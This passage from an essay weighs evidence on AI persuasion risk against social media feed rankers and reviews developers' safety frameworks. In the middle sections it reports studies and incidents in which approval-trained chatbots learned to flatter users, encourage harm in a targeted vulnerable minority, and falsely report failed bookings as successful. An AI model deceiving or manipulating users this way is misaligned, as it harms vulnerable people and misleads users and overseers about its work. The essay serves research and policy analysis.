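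*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that persuading one voter costs $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. It concludes that chatbots were not yet a substantially greater threat, but that this could change if someone found a cheap way to get people talking to them. The estimate is from May 2025, and the 2026 trials used stronger models, but better arguments do not make it cheaper to reach people.

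Chatbots are now attracting that attention themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Most of those chatbots aren't instructed to persuade anyone, so the large effects above don't apply to them directly. But their owners, like feed owners, have reasons to keep people talking.

### Chatbots trained on approval

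Developers usually train chatbots on ratings from paid reviewers. User ratings, such as thumbs-up clicks, are free and plentiful, and training on them can make a product more popular. A model trained on them can learn to win approval by being useful or by pleasing people in ways that harm them, much as a feed ranker can raise viewing time by showing people videos that interest them or by making it harder to stop watching.

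Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They repeatedly retrained a model that its developer had already trained to be safe, using users' approval in four settings. In one, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as taking drugs and approved of replies that encouraged them to give in. The model began to do so within a few rounds of training. In another, the model could book travel, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

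The researchers then changed the setup so that only 2% of the therapist's users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from background details and gave them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The model did this without planning ahead. The therapy conversations lasted a single exchange, so training rewarded only the immediate reply. The model did not need to change users' preferences either, because it exploited vulnerabilities they already had. The researchers also tried rewarding results up to ten steps ahead, but harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, which they attribute to unstable training.

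Mixing in safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, had little effect on the behaviour. Removing harmful conversations from the training data stopped the travel chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk people out of travelling.

The study's main weakness is its simulated users. The researchers built them to reward harmful replies, so the experiments don't show how many real people would do so. But they show that a common training method can find and exploit even a small minority of such users if something in the conversation identifies them. Outsiders would struggle to notice this, as they would with a feed that tried to influence only wavering voters.

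OpenAI had a milder problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse their doubts and impulses. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. The company said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the signal that normally kept flattery in check.

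OpenAI said that users in small A/B tests, the kind of test that feed staff rely on, seemed to like the updated model, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. OpenAI's account is the only detailed evidence about the cause, and it doesn't separate the effect of user ratings from that of the other changes. The flattery was easy to notice because everyone got it. If a model flattered only the 2% of users who rewarded flattery, most users wouldn't see it.

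### Feeds of generated video

In September 2025 Meta introduced Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI released a similar app called Sora. A generated feed still uses a ranker, but the pool of candidates no longer depends on what people have filmed or written. A company could also use viewing time to train the video generator to make more of whatever held people's attention. The 2025 persuasion trials that ranked drafts worked partly like this. A system selected replies based on how much they were predicted to change people's opinions, but it did not retrain the model that wrote them. When OpenAI launched Sora, it said that it was not optimizing for time spent in the feed and that users could instruct the ranker in ordinary language.

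None of the trials in the table tested a generated feed. A video in a feed resembles a fixed message more than a conversation, because it can't answer the viewer. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, but the participants were paid to read it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent research that found political messages only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. The 2025 trials found only a small benefit from using personal information, which suggests that a video made for one viewer would not persuade much better than a good video made for everyone. A generated feed might still change opinions by showing people far more political material, if political videos held their attention.

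Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, and reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use it to hold text conversations with the public. On X, users can call Grok into a public argument and ask it who is right. Other people can read its answer without agreeing to a 14-minute session, and the same company runs Grok and ranks the posts in the argument.

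### Chatbots that carry advertising

Chatbots are starting to adopt the advertising business model of feeds. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with some American users in February 2026. It said the advertisements would be labelled and separate from the answers, and would not influence them. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see, with exceptions for sensitive subjects such as politics and health. A conversation can therefore affect a feed even if the chatbot does not try to persuade the user.

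A labelled advertisement beside an answer is a fixed message that the reader can ignore. A recommendation inside the answer would be closer to the persuasion trials, because the chatbot could respond to each of the reader's doubts. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to make purchases. They also warn that whoever supplies a persuasive model gains influence by deciding what it will and won't argue for, even if everyone has equal access to it. With a sponsored recommendation, that influence would go to whoever paid for it. The participants failed to notice false claims, which suggests that customers would struggle to spot a misleading recommendation.

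## What the feed evidence implies for fears of more capable persuasion systems

People draw opposite conclusions about AI persuasion from the evidence on social media feeds. Some are reassured that feed ranking, despite heavy funding and billions of users, has barely changed political identity. They infer that the limit comes from the audience and would also constrain a more capable system. Others are alarmed that a narrow system, with no general ability or goals of its own, can reach most of the public, be hard to inspect and serve its owner. They infer that a more persuasive narrow system would give its owner dangerous power. Both observations about feeds are largely true, but each inference also needs a premise that the feed evidence doesn't establish.

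### The case for reassurance

Much of the case for worrying less about AI persuasion comes from the "minimal effects" tradition in political science, which holds that campaigns and media rarely change how people vote. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) applies this view to generative AI. It cites a 2017 meta-analysis of 40 field experiments by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. Nine new experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. In a later trial, Aggarwal and colleagues showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. Product advertising also has small effects, with a 1% increase in advertising typically raising sales by about 0.1%.

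Simon and Altay attribute these results to how people treat information. Party loyalty often forms early in life and filters what people hear later. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust, and those who want false stories can already find plenty. AI can produce more and better false stories, but it can't make people look at them. Simon and Altay had doubted that the predicted wave of AI manipulation would decide the 2024 elections, and it did not.

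These campaign studies support reassurance better than the feed trials do, because campaigns are designed to change votes and engagement rankers aren't. But the studies mostly measure the effect of one more fixed message in a race where voters have already heard a great deal. They don't measure the effect of a system that can reply to voters. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with language models can change opinions on subjects from vaccines to conspiracy theories, but reply that the participants were paid to take part and that campaigns can reach people more cheaply in other ways.

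That reply still holds. Their other claim, that language models were not necessarily more effective than the best existing messages, looks weaker now that AI has out-argued champion debaters in text. The quiet elections of 2024 are also weak evidence about what will happen next. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that AI did not cause the feared catastrophe that year but warn against taking this as a sign of stability.

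### The case for alarm

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) made an early case that AI could cause serious harm through persuasion before anyone built a generally intelligent system. His list of tools includes "analyzers" that test messages, "feeders" that choose what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader. Most of these already existed in weak form, and he saw no reason they couldn't improve well before general AI arrived. Software can learn from millions of conversations, whereas past propagandists learned slowly from noisy signals.

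Kokotajlo labels the essay speculation. He expects gradual progress, improving defences and a modest decline in how well societies reason together, and doesn't expect AI to drive the world insane. He thinks even a modest decline would matter because it would make people worse at solving every other problem, including AI safety. He put a 5% chance on persuasion tools mattering more than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

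In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes defined three systems and estimated the chance that each would become technically possible at least a year before AI could carry out long-term strategic plans. The estimates assume about $100 million of dedicated effort, and she calls them "very made-up numbers".

| System | What would happen with about half the people who use it | Estimated chance |
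| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly competent persuader | They talk to an AI that they know may be lying, and for the next few days trust it above other sources | 15% |
| Companion | After some months they have an emotional bond with it, and it sways them about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They trust its advice above their friends' and let it filter their news | 30% |

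Barnes wrote that the impact of persuasion on social media was "probably overblown" and that social media probably doesn't increase polarization. She also accepted the evolutionary argument that people who were easily fooled by strangers would have fared badly, so few easy tricks should still work. The null results published in 2023 are therefore roughly what she expected. They are a bigger problem for Kokotajlo's argument, because he cited an apparent decline in public reasoning during the 2010s as a sign that persuasion tools were gaining influence. The feed trials weaken that piece of support, though it was only one of about ten.

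Barnes thinks personal interaction time is the scarce resource in persuasion. Friends and partners probably influence people more than strangers and advertisements do, and an AI system could spend as much time with someone as a friend does. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* develops this point, arguing that the danger lies in an AI so useful that it makes sense to trust it, not in the salesman people wrongly picture. According to Simon and Altay, only 27% of people trust generative AI for political news and 7% use it for that purpose, so this kind of influence over politics has a lot of room to grow.

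Other writers worry more about AI persuading a few powerful people than about it persuading the public. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* names the heads of AI companies as the first and most obvious targets, and a speaker in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes influence over a person as a weak link that could lead to other failures, such as the theft of a model's weights. Feed trials can't test either claim, because an average over 20,000 Facebook users is almost no evidence of how an AI system would influence one executive who consults it all day.

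The feed evidence supports the alarming premises about reach, secrecy and ownership, but a persuasive AI system doesn't automatically get a feed's reach, because people have to be willing to listen to it. The companies best placed to use such a system are those that already own a popular feed, assistant or companion.

### Where feeds and persuasion systems differ

The most important difference between the feed ranker tested in 2020 and a system built to persuade is the objective. The ranker chose posts for engagement, so any persuasion was a side effect. Suppose engagement and persuasiveness each follow a bell curve across posts, with a correlation of 0.1 between them. The most engaging of 1,000 posts would then be, on average, about 0.3 standard deviations (SD) more persuasive than a typical post, while the most persuasive would be about 3.2 SD above it. Nobody knows the true correlation,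 but if it is this low, a company could spend billions selecting for engagement and gain little persuasion.

A company could train an AI for persuasion cheaply. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to have 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI and report their opinions afterward. That is about 400 conversations for every person in the 2025 British trials. The main drawback, she says, is that what people say just after a conversation may not be what they believe a month later, so a system trained this way might learn to win polite agreement.

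The dose differs too. Participants whose phones the 2020 researchers tracked spent about 43 minutes a day on Facebook, and politics made up 6.9% of the median user's feed. If people spend equal time on each post, that is about three minutes of politics a day, from both sides and on every subject. Conversations in the 2026 persuasion trials lasted a median of 14 minutes, with the persuader arguing one side of one question. But a low dose doesn't explain the advertising results well, because someone who has seen 754 political ads has had a large dose, and those ads still moved few votes.

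A ranker is also limited to choosing among posts people have written. Simon and Altay doubt that better-made messages would change much, because crude ones already serve their purpose and people judge a claim by its source. This seems right for posts in a feed. For conversations, they rely partly on a study in which a chatbot reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in a real one, the CIA's MK-Ultra programme. That suggests people respond to facts, which would make falsehoods harder to argue for. The 2026 trials are less reassuring, because the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

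Length of exposure could favour either view. The effect of a single conversation mostly fades, but Barnes points out that a persuader doesn't need a permanent effect if people come back before it wears off. The average conversation in the 2025 British trials moved opinions by 9.4 points, and about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. If someone had one such conversation a month, and each worked as well as the first, their opinion would settle into a cycle between about 6 and 16 points from where it began:

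just after each conversation = 9.4 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 15.7

just before the next = 0.4 × 15.7 ≈ 6.3

Assuming that every conversation works equally well probably overstates the total effect, since the first conversation is likely to use the best arguments. Repetition can also fail or backfire. Simon and Altay cite a study in which repeating Donald Trump's false statements raised belief in them among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats. In other work they cite, repetition stopped increasing belief when people distrusted the source.

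One reply to the worry about AI companions draws on research on couples, which finds that people tend to choose partners who already share their politics and that their views converge only modestly afterwards. If so, a companion could meet Barnes's benchmark, swaying people as much as an opinionated partner does, and still change few votes. But couples who start out agreeing have little to persuade each other of, so they are weak evidence about a companion whose owner wants to change its user's views.

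The last difference is competition, since only one side spoke in the persuasion trials, while voters in a campaign hear from both. If two equally good persuaders move people by 10 points in opposite directions and each has half the conversations, the average doesn't change. If the conversations split 60 to 40, the average moves by 2 points. Barnes's benchmark for a highly competent persuader makes an exception for people whom another system persuades back.

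Kokotajlo agrees that equal access to persuasion tools might leave the balance between ideologies unchanged, but he expects access to be unequal. He thinks it possible but unlikely that better arguments on all sides would help the truth win. Barnes adds that people who fear manipulation may keep themselves and their children away from opposing AI systems, which would remove the competition. The average could also stay balanced while the gap between groups grows, since each group could use the tools to make its own members more devoted.

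### How far a null result should move belief

A null result is evidence against a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis predicted something else. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let S be the claim that an AI system built to persuade could durably change the political choices of many of its users. After a null result, the probability of S is:

P(S | null) = P(null | S) × P(S) ÷ [P(null | S) × P(S) + P(null | not S) × P(not S)]

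Suppose someone in 2019 thought there was a 30% chance of S, the claim that strong persuasion is possible. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the feed trials were certain to find nothing if S was false. The probability of S after a null result then depends on P(null | S), the chance that the trials would find nothing even if S was true. The trials could have found an effect only if the engagement ranker was already using strong persuasion in 2020 and the trials were able to detect it.

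Say there was a 10% chance that the ranker had happened to learn strong persuasion while optimizing for clicks, and a 50% chance that the trials would have detected it. Given S, the chance of a positive result is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, so P(null | S) is 95%. The new probability of S is (0.95 × 0.3) ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.7), or about 29%, which is one percentage point below this person's original 30%.

| Chance that the ranker was already using strong persuasion, if S is true | Chance that the trials would detect it | P(null given S) | Belief in S after the null result |
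| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50% | 95% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 24% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 95% | 5% | 2% |

The numbers are invented, but the table shows who should change their minds. The bottom row also applies to the claim that Facebook's 2020 feed was quickly and strongly polarizing its users. That claim is about the ranker itself, and the trials could readily detect a quick, strong effect, so someone who gave the claim a 30% chance should now give it about 2%.

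How much the feed evidence should change someone's view of AI persuasion depends on what they already believed about feeds. Someone who accepted Stuart Russell's argument that rankers learn to change their users should have expected rankers to find strong persuasion if it existed. They should therefore lower their belief in strong AI persuasion more than someone who always thought of feeds as clumsy entertainment. A sceptic who cites the null results from feeds as evidence against persuasive chatbots needs the same premise. Anyone who thinks it was easier for rankers to match posts to existing tastes than to change those tastes can't also treat their failure to persuade as strong evidence against AI persuasion.

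Evidence from systems that try to persuade should count for more than evidence from feeds. If a shift as large as the one in the 2026 conversation trials was twice as likely with S true as with S false, it would raise the belief in S in the first row from 29% to about 45%. The shift's fall to 1.9 points ten months later should lower that figure, since S is a claim about lasting change. The advertising studies should lower it too, though S concerns systems that can answer objections, which ads can't do.

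### Keeping powerful AI narrow

Some people who fear losing control of advanced AI propose that developers build powerful systems only for particular tasks, without general ability or the capacity to pursue long-term plans. Feed rankers are narrow in this sense and already have billions of users, so they provide some evidence of what the proposal would and wouldn't achieve.

The narrowness of feed rankers has had benefits. A ranker that scores posts cannot plan to prevent staff from switching it off, and no one worries that it will copy itself to another company's servers. When Facebook found that the weight its ranker gave the angry emoji was spreading misinformation, staff set that one weight to zero. But narrowness did not prevent the harm from the 2018 formula, let outsiders see what the ranker was doing, or limit what an owner could make it promote.

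Barnes gives a reason to expect the same gap with persuasion. Persuading someone in a conversation of minutes or hours needs only short-term planning. Developers can start by imitating skilled humans, and they can quickly judge success by what people say afterwards. She therefore thought strong persuasion could plausibly arrive several years before AI capable of long-term strategy. A rule that banned only systems able to make and pursue long plans would still allow these persuasive systems.

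A ban on systems with general knowledge might stop more strong persuaders. The most persuasive systems tested so far are general language models, and they seem to win by making many relevant claims on almost any subject, which a system limited to one task couldn't easily do. But in the 2025 trials, later-stage training made more difference than the projected gain from ten times as much computing power, so a developer might get much of the effect by specializing a modest model on a few political issues. Whether the ban would work depends on how much breadth persuasion needs, which the trials don't settle because they used only general models.

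Kokotajlo describes how a tool with no goals could still do lasting damage. A group uses a persuasion tool on its own members to make them more faithful to an ideology, finds that it works, and keeps using and improving it, with humans doing all the planning. He meant his essay's subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", to cover such cases. In replies to readers, he called that phrase a mistake in retrospect and agreed that the problem is more about competition between ideologies than about AI.

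Keeping AI narrow addresses the danger that a system will pursue plans of its own, but it does much less to stop people from using the system to influence one another. A policy aimed at persuasion would therefore also need rules about what a system is trained to increase, who may direct it and what outsiders may inspect.

Such rules can't depend on proving intent, because a ranker has none. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, describes a definition that doesn't require intent. Under it, researchers can call a system deceptive if its outputs are false or lead people to false beliefs. The review warns that such a broad definition may give up useful analytical tools, but it would at least let regulators cover feeds.

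### How developers class the risk

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. In December 2023, OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It graded each risk from low to critical.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which took effect in April, tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also created a lower tier of research categories, such as a model's ability to replicate itself or to underperform deliberately in tests. Persuasion is in neither tier. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would handle persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using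 its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's new framework required a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion probably fits the last criterion least well, because its harms would build up slowly. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) defended the downgrade, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more amorphous risk than help with a biological weapon. Another person quoted in the article called the downgrade a mistake, given the growing persuasive power of language models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, approved of some of the reorganization but objected to dropping persuasion entirely.

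Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) moved the other way, adding harmful manipulation to the abilities for which it sets a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company told Axios that it had developed new evaluations with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) described one such study in March. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to a comparison condition without AI, a model explicitly told to steer them, or a model without that explicit instruction, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour. The design separates how well a model manipulates people from how readily it does so unprompted.

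Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps the category but labels it exploratory and subject to substantial change. A model qualifies if it can reliably make large changes to what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, and if severe additional harm could reasonably follow. The definition gives no numerical threshold, so it's unclear whether a 12.9-point shift that mostly fades would count. Google recommends protecting these models against theft as strongly as models that could help with biological or cyber attacks. It argues against stricter protection because harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. The slower pace of harm seems to have been one of OpenAI's reasons for leaving persuasion out, whereas Google used it only to limit the safeguards.

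OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was available by May 2026 and explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations. The document lists harmful manipulation as a key risk category alongside cybersecurity, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI therefore assesses manipulation for regulators but leaves it out of its main voluntary framework.

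In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of that framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The concerns behind it, set out in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), were unrelated to persuasion. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and there were signs that its Astra model might reach the critical level for cybersecurity.

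These frameworks also leave out the systems that prompted the comparison. Google's framework covers frontier models, the most capable general ones, so the company's own YouTube recommender appears to fall outside it. It also defines misuse as threat actors using a model to cause harm, which doesn't obviously include a company tilting its own feed or chatbot toward a candidate. Simon and Altay concede that they can't rule out such steering by an AI company, whether to please politicians or for its own political reasons, but they expect all but the subtlest attempts to be discovered and provoke a backlash. For feeds, at least, outside audits are weakest at detecting subtle steering, in which an owner targets a small group of wavering voters.
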